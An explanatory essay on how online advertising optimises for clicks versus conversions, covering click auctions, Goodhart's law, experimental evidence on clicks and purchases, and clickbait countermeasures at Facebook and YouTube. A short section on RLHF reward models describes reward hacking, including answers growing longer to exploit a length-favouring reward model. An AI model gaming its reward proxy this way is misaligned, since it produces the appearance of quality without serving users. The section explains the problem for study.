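# Optimising for clicks and for conversions: advertising, and AI systems trained on user engagement

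## How online ads are sold, and what a proxy is

Online advertising is the sale of space on web pages and in apps to businesses that want to reach the people using them. Large sellers such as Google and Meta, the owner of Facebook, run automatic systems that pick an ad for each person every time a page loads, and someone has to decide what those systems should aim for. In the early years of search advertising, the aim was mostly clicks. Later it was increasingly purchases, sign-ups and other things people do after they click. Developers of AI chatbots now face a similar choice, because they can train a chatbot on signs of users' approval, such as a thumbs-up, or on evidence of whether its answers helped them.

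A man types "waterproof walking boots" into a search engine, and a boot shop's ad appears next to the results. Each time an ad is shown to a person counts as an impression. He clicks the ad, and his browser opens the shop's website. A click doesn't always lead to a site visit, because people tap ads by mistake or give up on a slow page. (Facebook's *Bidding Overview* lists link clicks and landing-page views as separate goals for an advertiser to choose from.) Two days later he comes back and buys a pair. The purchase is a conversion, the term for whatever later action the advertiser wants. Marketers call this path a funnel because people drop out at every step.

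Suppose the shop spends $20, the ad gets 1,000 impressions, 40 people click, and two of them buy. The click-through rate, the share of impressions that lead to a click, is 4%. The shop can state its cost as a CPM (cost per thousand impressions) of $20, a CPC (cost per click) of 50 cents, or a CPA (cost per acquisition, or conversion) of $10.

Ad spending can be recorded equally well per impression, per click or per sale, but the unit used for pricing determines who bears the risk. A shop that pays per impression loses money when nobody clicks. If it pays only for sales, the search engine earns nothing for the ad space when the shop's website is broken or its boots cost too much. In *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction*, Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2006) observed that online advertising has no unit that seems natural to everyone involved, because advertisers think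 in terms of customers who buy and search engines in terms of revenue per search. They described payment per click as a middle ground.

### Why the click became the unit

From 1994, websites sold most of their advertising by the impression, under contracts that typically started at a few thousand dollars a month. In 1997 GoTo.com, a search company later renamed Overture, began auctioning keywords at a price per click. Google (2002) followed with AdWords Select, which charged advertisers only when someone clicked, though it still sold its premium ads at a price per thousand impressions (CPM). In 2005, according to Edelman and colleagues, click auctions brought in over 98% of Google's $6.14 billion revenue.

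Splitting the risk was one attraction, but clicks also had practical advantages as data. A click happens on the platform's own page, so the platform can record it itself. A sale happens on the shop's site, and the platform learns of it only if the shop reports it, usually through tracking code. Click data also arrives sooner. OpenAI's *Billing & Payment*, a help page for the ads that OpenAI sells in ChatGPT, gives a delay of about 15 minutes for click figures, whereas the sale to the man with the boots took two days. Clicks are also much more numerous than sales, which makes their counts less subject to chance. Chance alone will typically move a count of 40 clicks by about 16% in either direction, but a count of two sales by about 70%, so an advertiser can compare two versions of an ad by their clicks long before it can compare them by their sales.

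### The click auction

Payment per click leaves the platform with a problem, which is that an ad nobody clicks earns nothing, however high the bid. GoTo ranked ads by bid alone. Google weighted each bid by how often it expected people to click. Varian (2009), in *Online Ad Auctions*, sets out the rule. Let $b_a$ be the amount advertiser $a$ bids for a click and $e_a$ the predicted click-through rate of its ad, leaving aside the effect of its position on the page. The auction puts the ads in order of

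$$b_a e_a$$

and the advertiser in position $s$ pays, for each click, the least that would keep it there:

$$p_s = \frac{b_{s+1}\,e_{s+1}}{e_s}$$

Multiplying an ad's bid per click by its click-through rate gives its score, which is the most the platform could expect to earn from showing it once. Say the boot shop bids 80 cents with a click-through rate of 4%, and a rival bids $1.00 with a rate of 2%. The shop's score is 3.2 cents and the rival's is 2 cents, so the shop takes the top position despite its lower bid. It pays the rival's score divided by its own click-through rate, which is 2 cents divided by 0.04, or 50 cents a click.

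The advertiser sets the bid, but the platform has to estimate the click-through rate, so selling clicks required the search engine to predict them. *Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) describes the system Google was then using, which estimated the probability of a click for each query and each candidate ad, many billions of times a day. It used logistic regression, which adds up weighted features of the query and the ad and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. The system adjusted the weights as new clicks and non-clicks arrived, so every impression supplied a training example. Google now ranks ads on more than the bid and the click-through rate. Google's *About Ad Rank* also lists the quality of the landing page, the context of the search and minimum thresholds that an ad must clear.

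Varian's formula has no term for sales, which affect it only through the bid. If the shop makes $16 on a pair of boots and one in twenty people who click buys a pair, a click is worth 80 cents to the shop, so it bid that amount. But 80 cents is an average over everyone who clicks, and the formula makes the ad more likely to appear where a click is likely, regardless of how likely a sale is.

### What the advertiser pays for, and what the system aims at

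Advertisers mostly went on paying for clicks, although people often say they stopped after finding that clicks were worth little. That account confuses three decisions that an advertiser can make separately. The billing event is what the advertiser pays for. The optimisation target is the event the system tries to produce when it chooses who sees the ad. The measure of success is what the advertiser uses afterwards to judge whether the money was well spent, such as profit or the cost of each new customer.

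Advertisers using Google's Conversion Optimizer, a tool that aims ads at purchases and sign-ups, "still pay per click", according to its help page. They set a price per conversion, and the system turns it into a bid per click using the predicted chance that a click will lead to a conversion. Facebook instead billed by the impression, the only option its *Billing Events* permits for campaigns that aim at conversions on an advertiser's own site. Facebook's bidding guide describes two settings for an advertiser promoting an app, both billed by the impression, which differ only in their target and therefore in who sees the ad. With reach as the target, about $10 buys 1,000 daily unique views. With installs as the target, the advertiser can bid $10 for each install.

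OpenAI went through this whole sequence in a few months of 2026. It first sold ChatGPT ads by CPM. In May it added payment per click, reasoning in *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) that a click "can be a meaningful signal that an ad was relevant". By late July advertisers could target conversions, according to TechWyse's *OpenAI Adds oCPC Bidding, Geo Exclusions, and Bulk API to ChatGPT Ads* (2026). Even then, in an example from OpenAI's *Conversion-Optimized Campaigns*, an advertiser bids $100 per conversion but still pays by the click.

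| Campaign | Billing event | Optimisation target |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT ads, "Views" (OpenAI) | Impression | Reach |
| ChatGPT ads, "Clicks" (OpenAI) | Click | Clicks |
| ChatGPT ads, "Conversions" (OpenAI) | Click or impression | One chosen conversion event |
| Conversion Optimizer (Google) | Click | Conversions near a stated cost |
| Off-site conversions (Facebook) | Impression | Conversions on the advertiser's site |

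Payment per sale is one of several ways to sell ads. Amazon's Associates programme, which Edelman and colleagues cite, pays websites a percentage of what the customers they refer spend. Platforms could switch to optimising for purchases without charging per sale, though.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing that matters. An ad system uses one when it optimises for clicks because the advertiser wants sales. Recorded sales can also be a proxy for the sales an ad caused, since some people would have bought the product without seeing the ad.

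The usual warning about proxies is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, he said that a pattern found in statistics tends to break down once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). The better-known wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about British universities in 1997.

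A common example of a failed proxy comes from Hanoi in 1902, where French officials paid a bounty for each rat's tail. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, recount that tailless rats were soon running around the city and that some residents bred rats for the money. They also point out that a proxy usually fails only partly, which the slogan obscures. A measure can become less reliable and still be worth using.

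People often make two different complaints about a proxy at once. The first is that it was never any good. If ads with more clicks have never brought in more sales, clicks were a poor stand-in for sales before anyone optimised for them, and an advertiser with decent records can find this out from those records. The second is that the proxy was good until someone optimised for it. In that case the old records look reassuring, and the problem shows up only in data gathered after the optimisation began.

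*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) turns this distinction into a definition. It starts from a base policy, meaning some ordinary way of behaving before optimisation. A reward is a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking has occurred if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. One test case is a traffic simulator in which average speed stands in for short commutes. The two are correlated under normal human driving, but once a learning algorithm maximises speed, the correlation breaks down and commutes get worse than they were at the start. A measure that doesn't correlate with the true reward under the base policy is a bad choice of measure, but it isn't a proxy by this definition and so can't be hacked in this sense.

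Why should pushing on a measure spoil it? *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) works with about the simplest model there is,

$$M = G + \xi$$

where $M$ is the measure, $G$ the goal and $\xi$ the error between them. Picking the cases with the highest $M$ picks for high $G$ and also for lucky errors. If goal and error are independent and both follow the normal bell curve, the damage is mild. With each quantity taken relative to its average,

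$$E[G \mid M] = \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_\xi^2}\, M$$

so a higher measure still means a better result on average, only at a discount. Things change when the error has a thick enough tail, so that enormous errors, though rare, are commoner than enormous successes. The very highest scores are then mostly error, and the paper shows that among those top scores the correlation between measure and goal can turn negative. How far one can safely push a proxy therefore depends on its worst errors, about which average performance gives little information.

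Luck in the selection is one of four mechanisms that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish, and advertising also illustrates the other three. A pattern that holds among ordinary ads may not hold for the most sensational ad yet written (they call this extremal). Moving an ad to where a reader's thumb rests on the phone raises clicks without raising interest (causal). A website owner who earns money per click may click on the ads himself (adversarial).

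### Reward models

Chatbots came to depend on a learned proxy through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, RLHF replaces the hand-written reward with a model of people's preferences. In the standard version, a language model writes two answers to the same question and a paid rater picks the better one. From many such choices the developer trains a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score $r$. Developers usually assume that the rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$, the same squeezing function that Google's click predictor used. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly, normally with a penalty for straying too far from its original behaviour. *The History and Risks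 of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) calls the reward model a core piece of the process.

A developer can train the reward model on whether users pressed thumbs-up, instead of on paid raters' feedback. The reward model then works roughly like the ad system, predicting a quick, plentiful reaction that the platform can record. But a click auction chooses among ads that advertisers have already written, while training changes the answers themselves, which gives a proxy more room to diverge from its goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a small example in which informative answers tend to be both longer and better. The reward model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality, and selecting for its score will then produce longer answers that are no better.

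## How well clicks predict purchases

Most published tests of whether clicks predict sales concern display ads, the banners and boxes beside articles and emails. Someone who searches for walking boots has already shown that they want some, but someone reading the news hasn't, and may click on a boot ad out of boredom or by accident.

### Who clicked on banners

The early evidence was about the people who clicked. Comscore, which measures internet use through a large panel of volunteers, studied display-ad clicks from July 2007 with Starcom, an agency that buys advertising, and Tacoda, a network that targeted ads using people's browsing habits. According to Comscore's *New Study Shows that Heavy Clickers Distort Reality of Display Advertising* (2008), 6% of American internet users made half of all clicks. These heavy clickers were more likely to be aged 25 to 44 and to live in households with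 incomes under $40,000. They spent four times as long online as people who didn't click and were more likely to visit gambling, auction and careers sites.

Comscore (2009) repeated the analysis with data from March 2009. The share of users who clicked on any display ad during the month had fallen from 32% to 16%, and a smaller group now made most of the clicks.

| Group | Share of users, 2007 | Share of clicks, 2007 | Share of users, 2009 | Share of clicks, 2009 |
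|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy clickers | 6% | 50% | 4% | 67% |
| Moderate clickers | 10% | 30% | 4% | 18% |
| Light clickers | 16% | 20% | 8% | 15% |
| Non-clickers | 68% | 0% | 84% | 0% |

In 2009, the average heavy clicker clicked about nine times as often as the average light clicker. A system that used clicks to choose whom to show ads to would have learned mostly about 4% of the public.

None of this shows that clickers don't buy. Buyers are also a small minority, so clicks could be rare, come from a few people, and still predict sales well if the same people clicked and bought. On spending, Comscore reported only that heavy clickers' purchases were not proportional to their time online. A heavy clicker who is online four times as long as a non-clicker and spends twice as much money would fit that description.

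The three companies also had something to gain. Tacoda sold a different way of choosing audiences, and Comscore ran studies for clients on how people behave after seeing ads they never click. Comscore's *The Click Remains Irrelevant* (2009), an announcement of a talk by its chairman, urged the industry to "get off this click crack".

In the 2008 announcement, however, Comscore's Erin Hunter conceded that clicks could remain a relevant measure for direct-response campaigns, whose ads are meant to bring in an order or a sign-up straight away. She objected to using clicks to judge ads that build a brand. Starcom's preliminary data had shown no link between clicks on a brand's ads and people's attitude to the brand. That left open whether clicks were a useful measure for an advertiser who only wanted sales.

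### Training on clicks and testing on purchases

In *Evaluating and Optimizing Online Advertising*, Dalessandro, Hook and colleagues tested clicks against actual purchases. All four worked at m6d, a firm that targeted display ads, and one was also a professor at New York University. They used 58 campaigns from 2011, for advertisers ranging from airlines and banks to shoe brands. In each campaign, m6d showed ads to about 5,000 randomly chosen browsers a day for one to five months. The firm recognised each browser by its cookie, a small identifying file, so a person with two devices would count twice. The random choice matters because an ordinary campaign shows its ads to people a model has already picked, so who clicks and buys depends partly on how the model selected them.

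For each browser, the team recorded whether it clicked on the ad, whether it visited certain pages on the brand's website, and whether it made a purchase after the ad appeared. For each campaign, they then trained one model to predict clicks, one to predict site visits and one to predict purchases. All three used the same information about each browser, such as the age of its cookie, its software and which of 100 popular websites it had visited. The team then tested how well each model ranked the browsers by how likely they were to buy. If clickers resemble buyers, a model that finds likely clickers well should also find likely buyers.

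The team scored the rankings with two measures, AUC and lift. AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen buyer above a randomly chosen non-buyer. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0.5 on average. Lift is the number of purchases made by the 20% of browsers that the model ranks highest, divided by the number expected from a random 20%. A lift of 1.5 therefore means that the top fifth made 30% of the purchases.

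The click-trained models had a mean AUC of 0.49 and a median of 0.51, statistically indistinguishable from picking browsers at random. The purchase-trained models averaged 0.53, which is low but reliably better than chance. The average lifts differed more:

| Information about each browser | Trained on clicks | Trained on site visits | Trained on purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cookie statistics | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.00 |
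| Cookie statistics and software | 0.80 | 1.53 | 1.25 |
| Cookie statistics, software and browsing history | 0.91 | 1.61 | 1.21 |

With the full information, the top fifth chosen by the click-trained model accounted for about 18% of purchases on average, slightly less than a random fifth would. The site-visit model's top fifth accounted for 32% and the purchase model's for 24%.

The finding is that resembling people who click was a poor sign that someone would buy. An ad system relies on that resemblance whenever it chooses whom to show an ad to. A man who clicks on a boot ad may well still be more likely to buy boots than one who ignores it. Dalessandro and colleagues also reported that in 42 of the campaigns nobody who clicked went on to buy, but clicks and purchases were both so rare that this could be chance.

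The information about the browsers was thin, since even the few campaigns with well over 100 purchases only reached an AUC of about 0.6. But the site-visit models used the same information and did much better, so the main problem was the clicks. Site visits work better partly because nearly every online buyer has to visit the shop's site, whereas many buyers see an ad, don't click, and visit on their own a few days later.

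The result has limits. The researchers' employer made its money by targeting ads using methods other than clicks, and they chose campaigns with relatively many purchases. Their data, from 2011, covered only display ads and no products sold purely offline. *Learning to Target* (2011) used data from more than 200 campaigns and reached a compatible conclusion, that maximising clicks doesn't necessarily maximise conversions. But it too studied how to choose audiences from their past behaviour, not ads shown in response to a search.

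The experiment also can't show whether clicks were always a poor proxy for purchases or became one under optimisation. Dalessandro and colleagues suspected they were seeing the effects of years of optimising for clicks. If the industry rewards whichever ad gets the most clicks, designers will produce flashing banners that promise prizes, and those attract people who were never going to buy. Clicks on plainer ads might have predicted purchases better.

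### Accidental and fraudulent clicks

Some clicks have nothing to do with interest in the product. Tolomei, Lalmas and colleagues (2018), in *You Must Have Clicked on this Ad by Mistake!*, studied ads in Yahoo's mobile apps and measured dwell time, the time between a click and the user's return to the app. For most ads, dwell times fell into three clusters, the shortest centred on about two seconds. They took the clicks in that cluster to be accidents, and estimated the cut-off at about 2.4 seconds on Android phones and 1.8 on Apple's. Dwell time was also a fair guide to a click's value. Across 40 ads, it was typically around 308 seconds for clicks that led to a conversion and 26 seconds for the rest.

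Kaplan and Shtoff (2023), in *Unbiased Filtering Of Accidental Clicks in Verizon Media Native Advertising*, count a click as accidental if the visit ends within three seconds. On the successor to Yahoo's ad network, 4.17% of all clicks and 6.37% of smartphone clicks were accidental by this measure. The true share may be higher, because the network had dwell times for only 13% of clicks and the paper treats all the others as intentional. The paper also compares two campaigns in the same position on the same site. One had a click-through rate 45.5% higher than the other, but its rate of accidental clicks was only 6.1% higher. So accidental clicks depend mostly on the ad's position and the device, and very little on the ad itself. A model trained on them will overestimate the ad's appeal.

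Leaving accidental clicks out of the training data makes a model underestimate what an ad will earn, because the network still charges for those clicks. The ad will then lose auctions it should have won. Tolomei and colleagues had reported small gains from leaving them out, with revenue up 0.2%. But Kaplan and Shtoff say the network never adopted the change, because the model predicted too few clicks in live tests.

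Normally, an impression is labelled 1 in the training data if it was clicked and 0 if it wasn't. Their own solution was to label every impression that lacked an intentional click with a small probability, the estimated chance of an accidental click given the device, the site and so on. This keeps the predicted total number of clicks accurate without crediting particular ads for accidental clicks. In a live test, the network's revenue from clicks rose by 1.18%, but advertisers may not have sold any more as a result.

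If only around one click in twenty is an accident, accidents can't explain why click-trained models did no better than chance. Fraud, such as website owners clicking on the ads they are paid to show, might explain more of it, because those clicks come from browsers that never buy anything. A model trained on them will select similar browsers, which could push its performance below chance. Dalessandro and colleagues suggested fraud as one possible reason for their result and noted that people in the industry believed it was rampant, but they didn't measure it. Lifts of 0.8 or 0.9 would be equally consistent with a lot of fraud and with ads designed to attract habitual clickers.

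### When a proxy beats the real outcome

Models trained on site visits predicted purchases better than models trained on purchases, because purchases were so rare. In almost half of the 58 campaigns, fewer than one impression in a million led to a sale. If a model has only four buyers to learn from and three of them happen to use an old version of Windows, it will treat an old version of Windows as a sign that someone will buy. Site visits are much more common, so coincidences like this average out.

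Statisticians describe this as a trade-off between bias and variance. Bias is a systematic error, which here comes from the ways in which visitors differ from buyers. Variance is the error due to chance, which shrinks as data accumulate. The expected squared error of an estimate is

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Suppose a shop wants to compare two versions of its checkout page. It runs an A/B test, randomly showing each version to $n$ customers (each group is called an arm), and about half of the customers complete their orders. If the shop counts completed orders, its estimate of the difference between the two pages has no bias. Its variance is the sum of the variances of the two rates:

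$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n} = \frac{0.5}{n}$$

Now suppose it also has a proxy so plentiful that chance hardly affects it, but which misstates the difference by 3 percentage points. The proxy's squared error is $0.03^2 = 0.0009$. Counting orders is more accurate once $0.5/n$ falls below 0.0009, which happens at about 556 customers per arm. With 100 customers per arm, the direct count is typically off by 7 points and the shop should use the proxy. With 5,000 it is off by 1 point, while the proxy is still off by 3, and no amount of further proxy data will improve it. (A real proxy also has some noise of its own, as the boot ad's 40 clicks did.)

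The crossover comes after many more impressions when the outcome is rarer. At the boot shop's rate of two sales per 1,000 impressions, with a proxy bias of the same relative size (6% of the sales rate), direct counting needs about 277,000 impressions per arm to outperform the proxy. The difference in sales is much smaller, about 550 per arm compared with 280 completed orders in the checkout test. Whether direct counting outperforms the proxy therefore depends roughly on how many purchases an advertiser has recorded, and most small advertisers have recorded few.

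According to the theory, training on purchases should overtake training on site visits once there are enough purchases. The 58 campaigns neither confirm nor refute this, because only four had hundreds of purchases, and among those four neither kind of training was clearly better. The advantage of training on site visits comes from the campaigns with few purchases.

An advertiser can use both clicks and purchases, however. Bastani (2018), in *Predicting with Proxies*, developed a way to combine plentiful clicks with a few purchases, and tested it on hotel searches at the travel site Expedia. The data covered more than 2.2 million appearances of hotels in randomly ordered search results, with clicks about ten times as common as bookings. She fitted one model to the clicks and another to the bookings, and the two were almost the same, apart from the effect of price. A high price discouraged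 booking far more than clicking, presumably because people can look at an expensive hotel without paying for it.

Clicks predicted purchases much better in the Expedia data than in the banner experiments. The most likely explanation is that everyone in the Expedia data was already looking for a hotel. Expedia's listings aren't search ads, but the people who see them are in a similar position to someone who searches for "waterproof walking boots", so it would be a mistake to apply the banner results to search ads without testing them there.

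Bastani's method first fits a model to the clicks, which gives each feature $j$ (price, star rating and so on) a weight $\hat\beta_j^{\text{click}}$. It then adjusts those weights using the $n$ impressions for which bookings are known:

$$\hat\beta = \arg\min_{\beta}\ \left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\beta; x_i, y_i) + \lambda \sum_j \left|\beta_j - \hat\beta_j^{\text{click}}\right|\right]$$

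Here $x_i$ describes an impression, $y_i$ records whether it led to a booking, and $\ell$ measures how badly the weights predict $y_i$. The second term penalises moving any weight away from its click-based value, and $\lambda$ sets how heavy the penalty is. Most weights therefore keep their click-based values, and a weight changes only when the bookings give strong evidence for changing it.

Bastani tested this on random samples of just 10,000 impressions. The combined model closed half the gap between the best of the usual methods and a model trained on all the bookings in the full dataset, and in about 70% of trials it correctly identified price as a source of bias. The method relies on clicks and purchases differing in only a few respects. When she simulated data in which they differed a little in every respect, the method was only slightly better than training on both kinds of data with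 extra weight on purchases.

### The comparison at Meta

*Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest later test, which ran for a week in autumn 2021 on 70,909 live Facebook and Instagram campaigns optimised for purchases. In each campaign, Meta set aside two groups, each with 5% of the audience and budget. It kept aiming the ads at likely buyers in one group and aimed the same ads at likely clickers in the other. It withheld the ads from a random tenth of the people in each group so that the researchers could count only the customers the ads had brought in.

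Campaigns optimised for purchases had a median cost of $38.16 per additional customer. With the typical loss from optimising for clicks instead, that cost would rise to $49.93, an increase of 31%. About 90% of campaigns did worse when optimised for clicks.

In other words, a campaign aimed at clicks brought in roughly three-quarters as many customers per dollar as one aimed at purchases. This looks much better for clicks than the 2011 coin-toss result, but the two aren't directly comparable. The Meta experiment had no comparison group of randomly chosen people, some of whom would also have bought something, so it can't show whether aiming at clicks was any better than choosing people at random. Meta's click predictions also drew on a vast amount of information about its users, some of it derived from their past purchases. However, the experiment used a simpler click model than Meta normally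 does, and a separate test found that the simpler model raised the cost per purchase by about 10%. Two of the four researchers worked for Meta, which sells targeting based on purchase data, and the figures leave out purchases in physical shops and by people who had opted out of tracking.

The main results cover only campaigns that could expect at least 50 purchases a week, the minimum that Meta recommends for this kind of targeting. When Wernerfelt and colleagues reran the analysis on all 187,922 campaigns, 63% of which were below the minimum, costs were higher and the percentage loss from switching to clicks was about the same. This is unexpected, because the reasons that made site visits the better training data in 2011 might also favour clicks in campaigns with few purchases. One possible explanation is that Meta can learn what buyers look like from thousands of other advertisers, while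 each of m6d's models was trained on a single campaign.

The gap was still there six months later, when the researchers looked at purchases again for one week. The median cost per additional customer was then $112.69 for ads aimed at purchases. The typical loss from aiming at clicks would have raised it by 37%, to $154.77.

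## Clickbait and what platforms put in place of clicks

Publishers and social networks also optimised for clicks, but most of them couldn't switch to optimising for purchases when clicks proved misleading, because someone who reads an article or watches a video usually buys nothing. A platform that stops ranking by clicks therefore has to find another sign that the item was worth the person's time.

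### What counts as clickbait

Clickbait wins a click with a promise that the content doesn't keep. Business Insider gives an example from YouTube's early years, when a user might click to see footage of a fight and get a man in his living room talking about the punch. A headline isn't clickbait in this sense if it makes a good article sound as interesting as it is, however many people click on it. Click counts can't distinguish the two, because people click before they see the content.

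Facebook's staff used a wider definition. In *News Feed FYI*, El-Arini and Tang (2014) defined clickbait as a headline that encourages people to click without telling them much about what they will see. In *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed*, Peysakhovich and Hendrix (2016) counted a headline as clickbait if it withholds information needed to understand the article or if it exaggerates. An exaggerated headline misleads readers about the article, but one that withholds information may still describe it accurately. For example, "You'll Never Believe Who Tripped and Fell on the Red Carpet" can lead to an article that names the person who tripped. The objection is that the headline could have given the name and saved the reader a click.

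A misleading headline can reduce what readers learn from an accurate article. *Exaggerated and Questioning Clickbait Headlines and Their Influence on Media Learning* reports two experiments, with 629 and 1,674 participants. People who read the full article under an accurate headline recognised and understood the most. Corrections within the article were probably not enough to undo the effect of a clickbait headline.

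### Selection and adaptation

Optimising for clicks spreads clickbait through selection and adaptation. In selection, a ranking system moves the items that draw clicks to the top, which would happen even if publishers didn't change what they wrote. In adaptation, publishers notice what does well and make more of it. A platform can counter selection by ranking the existing items differently, but publishers will then adapt to the new ranking.

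Upworthy, an American website founded in 2012, wrote and tested its headlines in-house. Its editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story and chose the most promising to test. Software then showed each visitor one version at random, usually out of four or five, and counted the clicks. Researchers later published the tests from January 2013 to April 2015 as the Upworthy Research Archive.

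*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these tests, covering 53,699 headlines and more than 205 million impressions. The average click-through rate was 1.39%. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes, so one more negative word would raise the average rate to about 1.42%.

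The gaps between headlines within a single test were often much larger. Four headlines for one story about cannabis had click-through rates between 0.58% and 0.94%. Some of that gap may be luck. The average headline in the analysis had about 3,800 impressions and 52 clicks, and chance alone typically moves a count of 52 by about 14%, so an editor who always runs the winning headline is selecting partly for luck.

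Earlier experiments disagreed about whether headlines that hold something back, which publishers call "curiosity gap" headlines, draw more clicks. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias (2025), in *When curiosity gaps backfire*, list nine results, of which three were negative, two positive and four inconclusive. They suspected that the effect depended on how much a headline held back. They scored headlines for concreteness from 0 to 5 by averaging ratings of the individual words ("tomato" scores 5 and "idea" 1.62), and compared the scores with clicks across 8,977 Upworthy tests. More concrete headlines drew more clicks in tests where the headlines were vague overall, but vaguer ones drew more where the headlines were already very concrete. Selecting for clicks therefore pushes headlines toward a moderate amount of information rather than as little as possible.

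Matias, Munger and colleagues, who maintain the archive, issued a correction saying that random assignment was doubtful in up to 7,004 tests run between June 2013 and January 2014, or 22% of the total. Seven teams that had published causal findings re-ran their analyses without the suspect tests, and none of the findings changed materially, according to the Upworthy Research Archive (2024). A more basic limit is that the tests recorded only clicks, so they show what kinds of headline win when headlines are chosen by clicks, but not how often the articles disappointed readers.

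The cleanest evidence for adaptation comes from an experiment with no ranking system. In *The Attention–Information Tradeoff*, Serra-Garcia (2025) had freelance professionals summarise scientific findings and varied how much they stood to gain from attracting attention. They wrote nearly 600 summaries, which the researcher tested on more than 3,700 readers. Writers with a stronger incentive to attract attention gave significantly less information but didn't get more facts wrong. They especially left out how the studies were done, according to UC San Diego's *Missing Information Can Misinform*.

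The attention-seeking summaries made more people want to read on, and interested readers ended up knowing more. But most readers didn't ask for more, and they came away knowing less and with more biased beliefs. A publisher that watches its click-through rate sees the benefit to the first group but not the harm to the second.

### Facebook looks at what happens after the click

By 2014 Facebook had surveyed people about what they preferred in their feeds, and 80% of the time they chose headlines that helped them decide, before clicking, whether to read the article. El-Arini and Tang announced two new ranking signals. One was whether people who clicked a link stayed away for a while or came straight back to Facebook, which is similar to the dwell time that Yahoo's researchers later used to spot accidental clicks on ads. The other compared the number of clicks with the number of likes and comments,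 since a link that many people open but few like or discuss has probably disappointed them.

Neither signal directly measures whether an article delivers what its headline promised. Digiday, a trade publication, objected that counting time away from Facebook could hurt publishers that deliver news efficiently. If a headline asks when a storm will arrive and the article answers in its first line, a satisfied reader is back within seconds.

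The change helped, but in 2016 Peysakhovich and Hendrix wrote that Pages were still relying on clickbait headlines. Facebook therefore added a filter that examined their wording. A team categorised tens of thousands of headlines as clickbait, and a program picked out the phrases common in those and rare in others, as an email spam filter does. Facebook then ranked links lower if they came from websites or Pages that repeatedly used clickbait headlines. The following year, as the journalism site Nieman Lab reported, it began judging individual posts as well and planned to extend its tests to other languages. Publishers can't beat a phrase filter by getting more clicks, but they can reword their headlines.

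The best evidence on whether fighting clickbait benefited Facebook comes from a long experiment described in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a review by academics and platform employees that draws on a workshop, published studies and leaked documents. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of its quality measures. Removing the measures against clickbait and "ads farms" made the biggest difference. After one month these users were more active by most metrics, with about 0.4% more impressions, but after two years they were less active than users with the normal feed. A one-month test would have led Facebook to conclude that fighting clickbait reduced activity.

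### YouTube counts minutes, then asks viewers

YouTube had made a similar change in March 2012. Until then it had optimised its search and suggestion features for views, so a user who opened several misleading videos while looking for the real one counted as several successes. YouTube said on its blog that it would now favour videos that increased the time people spent watching, counting both the video they clicked and those they watched afterwards.

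Total viewing time rose immediately. Cunningham and colleagues add that clicks fell in the short term, while retention (users continuing to return to the site) rose in the long term. That is a good result for a replacement signal, and it makes sense because viewers can spot a fake fight video within seconds, so it gets clicks but little viewing time.

Within months, some video makers told YouTube that they were making their videos shorter so that more viewers would reach the end, and others were making them longer to collect more minutes. YouTube replied that neither would reliably help, because it was optimising for the length of the whole viewing session. Fortune (2019) reported a more serious complaint from critics inside and outside the company, that watch time had favoured outlandish and offensive videos. By then, YouTube was working on a measure of "quality watch time" but had not settled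 how it would work.

As one remedy, YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Three weeks later, watch time was down 0.5%. After three months, it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook saw the same reversal with clickbait, but it took much longer.

As another remedy, YouTube surveys a sample of viewers about particular videos. Too few people answer for it to rank videos by the replies alone, so it trains a model on them to predict how everyone else would have answered, and uses the predictions in ranking. People tend to give almost anything four or five out of five, so one YouTube survey offered the options "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding". With four favourable options, the answers could still separate a decent video from a superb one.

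The predictions are weak. Cunningham and colleagues cite an unnamed platform in the workshop that reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual survey answers, so the predictions account for only about 4% of the variation in answers (0.2 squared). Predictions this weak can still improve a feed when they cover millions of items, but they are a poor guide to whether one person liked one video.

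### Facebook counts conversations

Facebook made its next, much larger change in January 2018. *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018) announced that the News Feed would prioritise posts likely to start conversations, especially among friends and family. Facebook called its target "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said research had shown that passively consuming media was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. He also said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. Internal documents gave a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually leave.

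Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, published the points that Facebook used to measure success:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare; RSVP | 30 |

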